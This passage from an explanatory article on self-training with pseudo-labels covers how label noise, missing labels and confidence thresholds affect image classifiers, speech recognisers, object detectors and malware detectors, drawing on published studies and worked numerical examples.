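The two rows with about 80% correct labels are the most useful comparison for self-training. The model's error was 0.52% with random label errors and 6.88% with GPT-4o's, about 13 times as high, even though GPT-4o's labels were slightly more precise. Fujimura and colleagues traced part of the difference to the cubic functions. GPT-4o mislabelled some of these, but most similar signals had the right label, so the student learned to classify them correctly. In one region of the feature space, however, GPT-4o labelled most of the cubic functions "sigmoid", and the student learned to make the same mistake on new signals.

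The student still scored much higher than GPT-4o, which got 80.20% on the test signals. It also beat a model trained on 90 correct labels, so losing 99% of the labels lowered the score more than having 18% of them wrong, even though the errors were systematic. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if only GPT-4o's wrong labels had been missing. About 7,350 correct labels would have remained, far more than the task seems to need, but few of them would have come from the region where GPT-4o was usually wrong.

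When only 40% of the labels were correct, random errors did much more harm than missing labels. The set contained 3,600 correct labels, yet the model did far worse than with 90 correct labels and no wrong ones. By the mutual-information formula, the noisy set contains about as much information as 1,200 correct labels, so training failed to extract most of it. Results also varied widely between the five runs.

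### How networks tolerate massive noise

The strongest evidence that wrong labels do little harm comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correct labels and added images with random labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network still recognised about 91% of MNIST digits, although only 11% of its training labels were right, compared with the 10% expected from random labelling alone. With ten random labels for each correct one, a larger network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

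Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to averaging. The network updates its weights using the average gradient over a batch of images. Gradients from random labels point in many different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point in a consistent direction. Larger batches cancel more of the noise, and lower learning rates also helped. Fujimura and colleagues used batches of 32, Rolnick and colleagues mostly used 128, and Guan and colleagues used 200. Batch size may be one reason the time-series model failed at a lower error rate than the digit classifiers tolerated.

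The network needs many more correct labels to tolerate the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and 10,000 when there were 50. Guan and colleagues' formula fits these results well. By that formula, the first set of 22,000 labels is equivalent to about 290 correct labels without noise, and the second set of 510,000 is equivalent to about 360. The extra noise in the second set cancelled almost all the benefit of having five times as many correct labels. If the formula is right, a few hundred correct labels would have been enough without the noise.

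Rolnick and colleagues also conclude that losing correct examples does more damage than adding noisy ones. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which does both at once. This is a good argument against a filter that discards many correct labels to remove a few wrong ones. But it doesn't show that a wrong label is better than none, since they found that correct labels always worked better than the same number of noisy labels.

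Their experiments with less uniform noise are closer to self-training. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and made some wrong labels more common than others. The network remained accurate as long as the right label for each class was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. Accuracy fell when the most common wrong label became as frequent as the right one.

In these tests, label errors could depend on an image's class but not on the image itself. Pseudo-label errors often depend on the image too. In the boundary example, 75% of class 1 has the right label, so the class as a whole easily passes the test. But every label between 6 and 7 is wrong, and averaging over more of those points can't produce a signal for class 1. The GPT-4o result shows the same problem in a real network, where the student inherited errors when the wrong label was the majority among similar signals.

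### Accurate labels for the easy images

Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, found that even very precise pseudo-labels were considerably less useful than true ones, so wrong labels are not the only problem. They classified 10,000 photographs of the sky into seven groups, such as clear sky, cirrus and mixed cloud. They first trained a model on between 1% and 40% of the true labels and used it to label the other photographs. They then kept the predictions with at least 95% confidence and continued training the model on these together with the true labels.

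The accepted labels were 94.6% to 97.7% correct and covered 34.5% to 66.6% of the unlabelled photographs. Because extra training can improve a model even without new labels, the researchers also trained a control model for the same number of steps on the true labels alone. Accuracy with pseudo-labelling ranged from 0.65 points below the control to 0.12 points above it.

The first model, trained on 299 true labels, had an accuracy of 69.95%. Self-training then added about 4,260 pseudo-labels, 97.4% of them correct, and accuracy ended at 69.4%. Training on 3,999 true labels from the start gave 73.0%. The number of labels doesn't explain this gap, because 3,999 is fewer than the true labels and pseudo-labels combined. However, the 3,999 labels were a random sample within each group, while the pseudo-labels came mainly from photographs that were already easy for the model.

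The table shows how uneven the selection was. For each group, it gives the coverage of photographs that truly belong to the group and the precision of accepted labels that assign photographs to it.

| True labels used | Clear sky, coverage | Clear sky, precision | Mixed cloud, coverage | Mixed cloud, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.5% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 33.3% |
| 3% | 81.2% | 99.5% | 6.2% | 69.0% |
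| 10% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 15.9% | 87.4% |
| 40% | 93.8% | 99.3% | 22.7% | 97.2% |

Clear skies were already the easiest group, so extra labels for them helped little. Mixed cloud was the hardest and received very few. With 1% of the true labels, the model accepted only about 15 of roughly 345 mixed photographs, and two thirds of the accepted "mixed" labels were wrong. Neither problem was visible in the overall precision, which was high.

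This result shows why the rule for missing labels has to assume that they are missing at random. If 56% of the labels are missing at random, 44% of the information remains. But if the missing labels are those that would have corrected the model's mistakes, most of the useful information may be gone. Bou Dagher and colleagues conclude that the main limit was how little new information the accepted labels contained. The same selection can occur when a language model abstains on the questions that are hardest for it.

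The test set may also have contributed, because it was probably harder than the training photographs or different in some other way. With 299 true labels, the model correctly classified roughly 84% of the unlabelled training photographs but only 70% of the test photographs, so even good labels for the training photographs might have had limited effect. The network's main layers also stayed fixed, which limited what it could learn from any labels. The study therefore shows that precise labels can be nearly useless, but it doesn't establish that this is usual.

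The damage was mild because the model kept its true labels, which included examples of every group. In test-time adaptation, the model may have no such labels. If the accepted pseudo-labels almost never include a class, nearly all of them lower that class's score, as the gradient formula showed. A filter can therefore contribute to collapse even if every label it accepts is correct.

### Quality against quantity

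*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), the standard method from the domain-adaptation tests, puts the quality of pseudo-labels ahead of their quantity by accepting one only if the model's confidence is at least 0.95. With just 250 true labels, it reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. More predictions pass this threshold as the model's confidence grows, and Sohn and colleagues suggest that training therefore moves naturally from easy images to harder ones.

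*SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a high threshold excludes too many correct pseudo-labels. The paper illustrates this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents, where only four points have true labels. FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch, which adjusts its threshold for each class, used more of the data, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong.

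The two-class rule helps decide, roughly, when adding more labels is worthwhile. If errors are random, n labels with an error rate of η are worth about n(1 − 2η)² correct ones. The model from the earlier example labels 600 of 1,000 images with 90% precision. If there are two classes, those 600 labels are worth about 384 correct ones. The table shows the effect of also using the model's labels for the other 400 images.

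| Precision on the other 400 | Overall precision | Worth of all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 314 |
| 70% | 82% | 410 |
| 80% | 86% | 518 |

Using all the labels is worse than using only 600 if 60% of the rest are correct, and better if 70% are, with a break-even point of about 67%. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, depending on how accurate the model is below its threshold. On the sky photographs, between 66% and 73% of the rejected predictions were correct, but that task has seven classes, so its break-even point would be different.

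Giving the weaker labels less weight avoids some of this trade-off. In the 60% case, the best weighting raises the worth of the whole set from 314 to 400, slightly more than the 384 of the confident labels alone. SoftMatch applies this idea by tracking the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the model's confidence. Labels with confidence above μ get full weight, and the others get

exp( −(confidence − μ)² / 2σ² )

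With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, a label with confidence 0.7 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with confidence 0.5 gets 0.01. SoftMatch also gives more weight to images from classes that the model predicts less often. Chen, Tao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on image and text classification, including tasks with classes of unequal size.

Distribution shift weakens the case for this weighting. SoftMatch's threshold falls with the model's confidence, and if about half of the predictions are above the mean, the total weight stays at or above half the maximum. This keeps the model from running out of labels, but under severe shift the model also trains on many of its own errors. Confidence may also fail to separate right labels from wrong ones under shift, as the domain-adaptation experiments showed, and a confident error gets full weight.

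In tests of different confidence thresholds, neither extreme works best. *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that raising FixMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 lowered performance by 1.9% with only 40 labelled images. The pseudo-labels became more accurate, but too few remained. The paper's own method uses a different task, which needs no labels, to train on images without a confident pseudo-label, and it could use the stricter threshold without losing accuracy. A missing label does less harm if the model can still learn from the image in another way.

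A better test of which labels are right can reduce both wrong and missing labels. *MarginMatch* (2023) compares three methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four true labels per class. FlexMatch left out 5% fewer images than FixMatch, but a much larger share of the labels it used were wrong. MarginMatch, which adds a second test to the confidence threshold, left out only slightly more images than FlexMatch, and its share of wrong labels was lower than FixMatch's.

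The best threshold also depends on the data. In image segmentation, *UniMatch V2* (2024) tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.98 on four data sets, each with two amounts of true labels. The usual 0.95 was best in four of the eight settings. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the best threshold was 0, which accepts every pseudo-label. The Cityscapes model had true labels from the same kind of scene, so its errors were probably less systematic than they would be after a shift.

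*Two-phase Pseudo Label Densification for Self-training based Domain Adaptation* (Shin, Woo and colleagues, 2020) tested the quantity argument under distribution shift by adapting a segmentation network from video-game images to Cityscapes. The score is the average overlap, in percent, between the predicted and true regions of each class. The unadapted network scored 33.3. An existing self-training method that started with the most confident 20% of predictions in each class, and raised that share every round, reached 47.0. Starting with 40% gave 47.1, and starting with 60% gave 45.7.

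Shin and colleagues then added labels more selectively. For each unlabelled pixel, their method takes the two most likely classes and checks how strongly nearby confident predictions support each one. It adds a label only if the combined evidence is strong enough. After six rounds, it starts using complete labels for the 30% of images in which the model is most confident, and it trains the network to produce similar outputs on the remaining images. The full method scored 51.2. Without the neighbour step, the complete labels came too early and the score fell to 38.1, far below the score with sparse labels but above that of the unadapted network.

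Only part of the 4.2-point gain came from having more labels. Changing the loss to tolerate wrong labels added 1.5 points before the researchers added any labels. The neighbour step then added 1.0 and the complete labels 0.6. Making outputs on the harder images resemble those on the easier ones added the remaining 1.1. More coverage helped, but only when some evidence beyond the model's confidence in each pixel supported the extra labels.

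## Speech recognisers and object detectors that learn to output nothing

Speech recognisers and object detectors both need an output that means nothing is there. A recogniser outputs "blank" for a slice of audio that adds no letter, and a detector outputs "background" for a region of an image that contains no object. These are usually the most common correct outputs, so they are also the best guess for a model that has learned little else. Once a model produces them too often, its pseudo-labels repeat them in the next round and agree with each other almost perfectly. In speech, this loop has produced models that return an empty transcript for every recording. In detection, training treats an object with no pseudo-label as background, which turns a missing label into a wrong one, but the documented failures look different from those in speech.

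### From audio frames to letters

A recogniser divides a recording into short frames and predicts a probability for each symbol in each frame. It doesn't know in advance which frames belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this with the blank symbol. As *CTC-DRO* (2025) explains, CTC merges neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then removes the blanks. If a dash stands for a blank, the 12 frames

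cc---aatttt-

become "cat". A frame-by-frame sequence like this is an alignment. Many alignments give the same transcript, so CTC multiplies the symbol probabilities along each alignment and adds up the results:

P(transcript) = Σ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₂

The training loss is −log P(transcript).

A blank can be the correct output for several reasons. *Lightweight Transducer Based on Frame-Level Criterion* (2024), which covers a related type of recogniser, lists silence, noise, too little information to identify a symbol, and a symbol the model has already output. According to *LegoSLM* (2025), blanks usually outnumber the other symbols in CTC output, and models tend to predict them more confidently.

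Suppose an uncertain model gives "blank" a probability of 0.4 in each of 12 frames, and "a" and "t" 0.3 each. The quickest way to make a pseudo-label is to take the most probable symbol in every frame, which gives 12 blanks and therefore an empty transcript. But the model gives the empty transcript a probability of only 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000, because only one alignment produces it. The transcript "a" is 27 times as probable because 78 alignments produce it.

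Training on the empty label raises the blank's score in all 12 frames, because the only alignment that fits it has a blank in every frame. By comparison, 5,005 alignments would fit the label "cat".

### Continuous pseudo-labelling

Early self-training methods for speech labelled a whole data set, trained a new model on it and repeated the process. In continuous pseudo-labelling, the model produces new labels while it trains. This is faster, but the model also trains on its own errors sooner.

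Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, studied a continuous method called slimIPL, which some of them had helped to develop. It works as follows:

1. The model trains on labelled speech alone for a set number of steps.
2. It labels some unlabelled recordings and stores them in a cache.
3. It then trains on a mixture of labelled recordings and cached ones.
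4. After using a cached recording, the algorithm replaces it with a newly labelled one with probability p. Otherwise it puts the recording back with its old label.

The cache slows the feedback because its labels come from earlier versions of the model. A teacher that is a running average of past models has a similar effect. But if the model drifts towards blanks for long enough, the cache fills with empty transcripts and the average drifts too. Berrebbi and colleagues report that both techniques can stabilise training, but that models still often collapsed when there was little labelled speech and no initial training on it. With no safeguard, models often reached all-blank output very quickly, which gives a word error rate of 100% because every word is missing.

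The experiments used LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, with either 10 or 100 hours of labelled speech. The labelled recordings came from the clean part of the collection, while the unlabelled ones also included harder speech, so the shift was mild.

With only 10 hours of labels, longer initial training raised the word error rate on clean speech from 14.3% after 10,000 steps to 22.9% after 40,000, probably because the model overfitted the small labelled set. Berrebbi and colleagues therefore tried skipping this stage, but the first pseudo-labels then came from an almost random model and had more than 90% of their words wrong.

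When p was 0.1, the model used each pseudo-label about ten times, and training diverged with both 10 and 100 hours of labelled speech. Replacing every recording after one use prevented this, but with 10 hours the error rate on harder speech was 32.1%, compared with 17.5% when the initial training was included. Keeping recordings in the cache but relabelling them after each use also prevented divergence and gave an error rate of 25.4%. The divergence at p = 0.1 therefore came from reusing old labels rather than repeating the same recordings.

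### Sampling the transcript

Berrebbi and colleagues' main remedy was to draw each frame's symbol at random from the predicted probabilities. They controlled the randomness with a temperature τ, raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of choosing the most likely symbol approaches 1. In the 12-frame example, the chance of an empty pseudo-label is 1 in 60,000 at τ = 1, about 28% at τ = 0.1, and 100% at τ = 0.

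The table shows word error rates on harder speech for runs that had no initial training and in which p rose from 0.1 to 1 during training. The last column also includes runs in which p stayed at 0.1, making 12 runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | 10 hours of labels | 100 hours of labels | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most probable symbol) | 21.4% | 10.2% | 3 of 12 |
| 0.1 | 21.2% | 10.3% | 3 of 12 |
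| 1 | 31.2% | 10.4% | 0 of 12 |
| Falling from 1 to 0.1 | 20.1% | 10.1% | 0 of 12 |

A temperature of 1 prevented divergence but made the labels noisy, which did considerable harm when training used 10 hours of true labels. Starting at 1 and gradually lowering the temperature still protected against divergence early on, when the model was weakest, and gave cleaner labels later.

Only one of the three divergences at temperature 0 happened with 10 hours of labelled data, so these runs don't show that less labelled data makes collapse more likely. The amount of labelled data did make a difference when the algorithm never refreshed the labels in its cache. Training with sampled labels then still worked with 100 hours, reaching an error rate of 13.5%, but diverged with 10.

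Sampling alone also failed when the unlabelled speech had five times its usual weight in training. Every such run diverged unless Berrebbi and colleagues added an adaptive cache, which is more likely to discard a recording if the model's new label for it differs greatly from the old one. With 10 hours of labels, the combination cut the error rate to 13.3%. The cache alone wasn't reliable, and one likely reason is that two empty transcripts are identical, so the cache treats them as stable.

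In the final tests, the full method helped mainly when labels were scarce. With 10 hours of labels, its error rate on harder speech was 13.6%, compared with 15.7% for slimIPL with initial training. With 100 hours, it was slightly worse than slimIPL, at 8.6% compared with 8.2%. On French recordings, it also gave a clear gain at 10 hours but none at 100.

### Why sampling helps

Berrebbi and colleagues suggest that sampling adds enough noise to keep the labels from becoming too uniform. There is also a mathematical reason to expect less drift. Suppose a model draws a transcript y with probability P(y) at τ = 1 and immediately trains on it. Its average gradient is

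−Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) = −∇ Σ P(y) = 0

because the probabilities of all transcripts always add up to one. Individual labels push the model in different directions, but on average the pushes cancel. The most probable symbols don't have this balance, because they always push towards what the model already favours.

The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because cached labels are slightly out of date and the model trains on distorted copies of the audio. Sampling also offers little protection once a model is confident. If the blank has a probability of 0.99 in each of 12 frames, 89% of sampled transcripts are empty.

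Soft labels also have an average gradient of zero when the teacher and student are identical, but they were less stable than hard ones. In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues (2022) trained models to match the predicted probabilities in each frame. A few symbols dominated every frame, and in runs that diverged, the models gradually assigned all the probability to the blank. With 10 hours of labelled speech, the researchers couldn't train a model on soft labels alone. Hard labels were stable in the same setup, which included initial training on labelled speech.

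They hypothesise that CTC loss keeps the letters from disappearing because it scores the transcript as a whole. If the label is "cat", an all-blank output has an infinite loss, so the model has to keep all three letters somewhere. A loss computed on each frame separately doesn't require this, so the blank's probability can rise a little in each frame until the letters disappear. Mixing the hard-label loss into the soft-label loss was the most effective way they found to stabilise training, which supports the hypothesis, but training still began to diverge slowly near the end.

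Controlling how often the model predicted blanks worked less well. Likhomanenko and colleagues tried to keep the average predictions close to uniform or to estimated symbol frequencies, as some image classification methods do to balance classes. This delayed divergence but didn't improve on their best results. One model trained with a related constraint eventually gave every symbol the same probability, so collapse doesn't always produce blanks.

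The training loss gave little warning of the collapse. In one very long run, the loss on unlabelled speech fell to zero because the model predicted blanks with certainty and its pseudo-labels were empty. The loss on labelled speech kept falling too. The model got only a few percent of words wrong on its labelled training recordings but returned empty transcripts for the unlabelled ones. It had memorised the labelled set, so the true labels in the training data hadn't prevented the collapse.

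Using a fixed teacher prevented the collapse. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained a model on 100 hours of labelled speech, had it label everything once, and trained a new model on those soft labels. The error rate on harder speech fell from 18% to about 14%, then to about 13% after a second round, and training remained stable throughout. The instability therefore probably came from the constantly changing labels. But continuous training with hard labels reached an error rate of 8.0%, so fixing the teacher also sacrificed much of the possible reduction in error.

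Choosing better transcripts may be an easier improvement. Beam search keeps many candidate transcripts and accounts for the different alignments that produce each one. With 10 hours of labels, it reduced the error rate from 18.8% to 16.8%, but with 100 hours it made almost no difference.

*Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that earlier adaptation methods for CTC recognisers minimised entropy frame by frame, which treats two alignments of "cat" as different outputs. The paper shows that minimising the entropy of whole transcripts is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the model samples transcripts and is penalised by the CTC loss of each. In the 12-frame example, the frame-by-frame method would raise the blank's probability in every frame, while the whole-transcript method would at first favour transcripts more probable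 than the empty one. Neither method would help if the empty transcript were already the most probable.

### A missing box becomes a wrong label

An object detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes many regions of an image and assigns each one an object class or "background". In self-training, a teacher draws boxes on unlabelled images, and the algorithm trains a student on the boxes above a confidence threshold. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander, 2025) describes the standard version, called mean teacher, in which the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

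In detection, a missing label makes an object count as background during training. A region counts as an object only if it overlaps a labelled box closely enough, so if the threshold removes the box around a truck, the regions covering the truck become examples of background. An image classifier can leave an uncertain image out of training, but a detector still trains on the area outside the boxes it keeps.

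In a hypothetical street photograph with 16 cars and 4 trucks, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds three correct car boxes, one correct truck box and three boxes around things that aren't vehicles.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes kept | 10 | 17 |
| Correct boxes | 9 | 13 |
| Boxes around non-objects | 1 | 4 |
| Objects trained as background | 11 | 7 |
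| Total errors | 12 | 11 |
| Precision of the boxes | 90% | 76% |
| Correct truck boxes | 0 | 1 |

The stricter threshold leaves 12 errors, one more than the looser threshold, even though its precision is much higher. Eleven of the 12 push the student towards "background", and trucks get no correct boxes. If this makes the student less confident about trucks, even fewer truck boxes will pass the threshold in the next round.

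Missing boxes can greatly outnumber wrong ones. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (VCR, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) adapted YOLOv10, a fast detector, from clear street scenes to the same scenes with artificial fog, without access to the original labelled images (the "source-free" condition). YOLOv10 has two output heads, one trained to draw a single box per object and one trained to allow several. The first head's boxes had a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 44.6%, where recall is the share of real objects that get a correct box. That is about 37 wrong boxes and 554 missing ones per 1,000 objects. The second head had a precision of 84.7% and a recall of 46.9%, or about 85 wrong boxes and 531 missing ones.

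VCR keeps the first head's high-confidence boxes and adds only those high-confidence boxes from the second head that barely overlap them. This raised the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, by 10.7%.

### Detectors that get worse as they train

Researchers have repeatedly seen mean-teacher training fail in source-free detection. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Periodically Exchange Teacher-Student for Source-Free Object Detection*, found that when the teacher's accuracy crashed, the student's did too. Making the teacher change more slowly didn't solve the problem. Their method adds a second teacher that stays fixed during each pass through the data and then swaps weights with the student. If the student has deteriorated, the swap returns it to an earlier state. *Dynamic Retraining-Updating Mean Teacher for Source-Free Object Detection* (2024) instead controls when to retrain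 the student and update the teacher, and adds a loss designed to limit the damage from noisy labels.

In *Simplifying Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Hao, Forest and Fink (2024) tested simpler options on the same change from clear to foggy streets. As an optional step before self-training, they updated the detector's batch-normalisation statistics using the foggy images, which requires no labels. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, for all classes and for trains, which are rare in these scenes. In every row with self-training, the student trained on heavily altered copies of the images.

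| Method | All classes | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.9 | 4.9 |
| New statistics only | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| Model trained on its own changing labels | 36.8 | 20.7 |
| Fixed labels | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| New statistics, then fixed labels | 44.5 | 53.0 |
| Mean teacher | 45.0 | 50.2 |

The mean teacher had the highest overall score, but its accuracy collapsed when training continued. Hao and colleagues stopped it at around 4,000 steps, which they had found to work best across their three tests. An operator without labelled test images wouldn't know when to stop. Hao and colleagues suspect that many earlier papers chose when to stop by looking at the test results, so published scores may not reflect later collapses.

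Updating the statistics and then training on fixed labels was the only method that trained stably. Training on fixed labels alone still led to a decline, even though the student couldn't affect the labels, so accuracy can fall without a feedback loop. A student can first learn the useful patterns in a fixed set of labels and later fit the labels' errors, including the missing boxes.

These studies report falling accuracy rather than detectors that stop drawing boxes. Lavoie and colleagues looked at which errors increased and found that the catch-all output was "car", not "background". They adapted a detector from Cityscapes to BDD100k, a larger set of driving images from other places and cameras, and kept the labelled Cityscapes images in training. The initial detector already labelled trucks, buses and motorcycles poorly. As self-training continued, it put more confident "car" boxes on trucks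 and buses, and on places with no labelled object. A detector can therefore miss trucks either by treating them as background or by labelling them as cars.

In their clearest experiment, the student first trained on labels from a separate, much larger model and scored 43.3 after 5,000 steps. It then switched to labels from its own mean teacher, and its accuracy fell steadily despite the good start.

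Another detector, FCOS, did worse than Faster R-CNN. Its confidence scores were much lower, and its accuracy on both old and new images dropped rapidly at every threshold Lavoie and colleagues tried, from 0.3 to 0.8. Low confidence would explain a shortage of boxes at 0.8, which could lead the detector to predict "background". This explanation is less convincing at 0.3, since many more boxes should pass.

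### Ignoring uncertain regions

One remedy is to stop treating every region without a box as background. The algorithm can train on boxes where the teacher's confidence is above 0.8 and ignore the loss in regions where it is between 0.5 and 0.8. In the street photograph, this leaves 8 errors, compared with 12 or 11 with a single threshold. One error is a box around a non-object, and the other seven are objects trained as background.

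*Hybrid supervised instance segmentation by learning label noise suppression* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to the related task of finding each object's exact outline. The method ignores the loss where two human-drawn boxes overlap, because it is unclear which object a pixel there belongs to. The images had no distribution shift, so the work doesn't test whether ignoring regions prevents collapse.

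Ignoring a region allows the method to abstain there again, but it doesn't supply the missing label. In the photograph, one truck is no longer labelled "background", but the other three still are, and none is labelled "truck". The method also depends on the teacher giving a missed object at least some confidence.

### Labels from another model

To remedy this, Lavoie and colleagues replaced the teacher. They used Cityscapes to train a detector on top of DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images, whose weights they kept fixed. This detector labelled all the BDD100k training images once, before the student began to learn from them. The student scored 47.8 with these labels and 35.3 with labels from its own mean teacher.

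Better labels explain part of the gain, since the largest external labeller scored 51.1. But a smaller version scored only 42.7, and its student still reached 46.0. The student that switched to self-labelling scored 43.3 when it switched, slightly higher than the smaller labeller, and then declined. A labeller's overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether its labels help. An external model probably makes different mistakes from the student, and its labels don't change when the student does.

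Alternating between external labels and the student's own gave 47.3, close to the result with external labels alone, so a regular supply of independent labels may be enough to prevent the decline. The approach requires a suitable external model, whose errors can still be systematic.

### Pruning boxes

A detector can also train on external labels after another model has removed the least plausible ones. Griffin and Corso (2026) did this in *The Label Imitation Game*, using boxes from models that find objects from text descriptions. Their labels didn't come from self-training, so the results show how pruning affects a set of noisy boxes, but not whether it stops a feedback loop.

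For each class, the method takes up to 1,000 of the highest-confidence boxes as references. A pruning network compares the image inside each box with groups of ten references and rejects the box if the image doesn't seem to belong with them. Griffin and Corso trained the basic version only on image-classification data. They tuned a second version on detection data, including up to 100 human labels per class.

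The table gives averages, in percent, over three labelling models and a range of confidence thresholds. VOC contains everyday photographs and BDD contains driving scenes. The last column gives the detection score of a new detector trained on the labels.

| Labels | Precision | Recall | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, unpruned | 56.2 | 81.5 | 65.6 |
| VOC, basic pruning | 62.8 | 79.4 | 67.5 |
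| VOC, tuned pruning | 67.7 | 78.8 | 68.5 |
| BDD, unpruned | 41.1 | 26.7 | 25.3 |
| BDD, basic pruning | 42.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| BDD, tuned pruning | 45.9 | 24.3 | 26.9 |

On VOC, pruning removed many wrong boxes and few right ones, and the new detector improved. On BDD, the basic version of pruning removed about a fifth of all boxes, but the detector did not improve. Precision rose by less than two points while recall fell by 2.5, so the harm from losing correct boxes probably cancelled the gain from removing wrong ones. The tuned version lost about as much recall but gained more precision, and the detector improved slightly.

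Pruning can't add the boxes the labelling model missed. On BDD, even a perfect filter that removed every badly placed box would have raised the detector's score only from 25.3 to 30.6. Pruning also can't fully correct a box with the right position but the wrong class. If a truck has a "car" box, removing the box means the truck is treated as background unless the algorithm also ignores that region. And if most of the confident "car" boxes contained trucks, the references would contain trucks too, so the pruning network might keep these boxes.

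Griffin and Corso report that pruning "revived" some classes. On LVIS, a data set with 1,203 classes, detectors trained on unpruned labels at a threshold of 0.1 found no objects in the 259 weakest classes. After basic pruning, detectors recovered some recall in 27 of these classes with one labelling model and in 10 with another, which suggests that wrong boxes had kept detectors from learning from some usable labels. But the average detection score across the weakest classes rose only from 0.07 to 0.09 out of 100.

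## Malware and jailbreak detectors retrained on their own labels

Security detectors classify inputs as malicious or benign. Some check programs for malware, and others check requests to a language model for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the model's safety training. "Benign" is the natural catch-all output because most inputs are harmless and because attackers keep changing their work until detectors let it through. These changes can be a response to the detector itself, unlike a natural shift such as fog in images.

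Attacks change, and detectors go out of date faster than people can label new examples. Security researchers call this kind of distribution shift concept drift. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 300,000 new Android malware samples a month, while analysts can review only about 80 a day by hand. Self-training is an obvious way to try to keep up. It has matched human labels in one case and made detectors worse in others.

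### A new family labelled benign

A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour. Suppose a detector represents each Android app as a list of yes/no features, such as the permissions the app requests. It adds up a learned weight for every feature present and labels the app malware if the total is above zero. An app from a new malware family has 50 features whose weights total −0.3, so the detector labels it benign.

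If the next training step lowers the weight of each of those features by 0.02, the app's total falls to −1.3. Other apps in the family share most of the features, so their totals fall too. The error can also spread to older malware. A known malicious app with 30 of the 50 features and a total of 0.5 falls by 0.6 to −0.1, so the detector now labels it benign. Correct labels for older malware raise the weights again, but fewer arrive as the older families die out.

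High precision in a detector's "benign" labels can hide how much malware it misses. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on Android apps from 2019 and tested it on apps from July 2020 to December 2021. Without updates, the detector missed 65.6% of the malware and flagged 0.66% of the benign apps. The test set had 20,106 benign apps and 822 malicious ones. At those rates, about 97% of the detector's "benign" labels are right, even though they include about 540 of the malicious apps.

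In *MORPH*, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) argue that "malware" labels are more trustworthy than "benign" ones because false alarms are rare. But even a low false-alarm rate can make many "malware" labels wrong when benign samples far outnumber malware. The XGBoost detector would raise about 130 false alarms for 280 correct detections, so only about 68% of its "malware" labels would be right. A better reason to accept uncertain "malware" labels is that without them nothing trains the detector to recognise the new family.

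### DroidEvolver and self-poisoning

*DroidEvolver* (2019) introduced an Android malware detector that updates itself during use without any true labels. It starts with five linear models trained on labelled apps. For each new app, it works roughly as follows:

1. Each model gives the app a score.
2. The system takes a weighted sum of the scores, leaving out models that it judges to be out of date. This sum determines the pseudo-label.
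3. The system retrains the models that deviate from the ensemble, using the ensemble's label as the truth.

Suppose five models score a malicious app from a new family, where a negative score means benign. Four give it −0.5, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.9, and the fifth gives it +0.6. With equal weights the total is −1.9, so the pseudo-label is "benign". The system then retrains the fifth model, the only one that was right, to agree with the others. This removes the disagreement, which was the only sign of a possible mistake. Models trained on the same old apps are likely to miss the same new family, so an ensemble is less able to correct this kind of mistake than a fault in one model.

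*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) re-examined DroidEvolver using more realistic proportions of benign apps and malware. Alam and colleagues report that DroidEvolver's performance dropped suddenly and severely because of confirmation bias, which security researchers also call self-poisoning. The proportions probably mattered because self-training is more likely to lose a rare class, as in the two-cluster model.

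Kan and colleagues' revised version of DroidEvolver, DroidEvolver++, still deteriorated quickly when it relied on pseudo-labels alone. In the MORPH study, Alam and colleagues ran DroidEvolver++ with and without updates and found that updating lowered its F1 score by 2.65%. Its average F1 was 23.3%, compared with 53.8% for MORPH. The first comparison is better evidence of self-poisoning because it uses the same models, whereas MORPH also differs in using a neural network and keeping the original labelled apps in training.

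Self-poisoning can bias a detector toward either "malware" or "benign". The ADAPT study also tested an adaptive random forest, which updates a set of decision trees as data arrive. On a set of Windows programs, slightly more than half of them malicious, it flagged 91.8% of the benign programs and labelled about 95% of all programs as malware. On PDF files, about 13% of them malicious, it missed 80% of the malware and raised almost no false alarms. In both cases, it was biased toward the more common class. DroidEvolver++ showed the opposite bias on the same PDFs, missing only 0.28% of the malware but flagging 19.3% of the benign files.

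### Different thresholds for malware and benign

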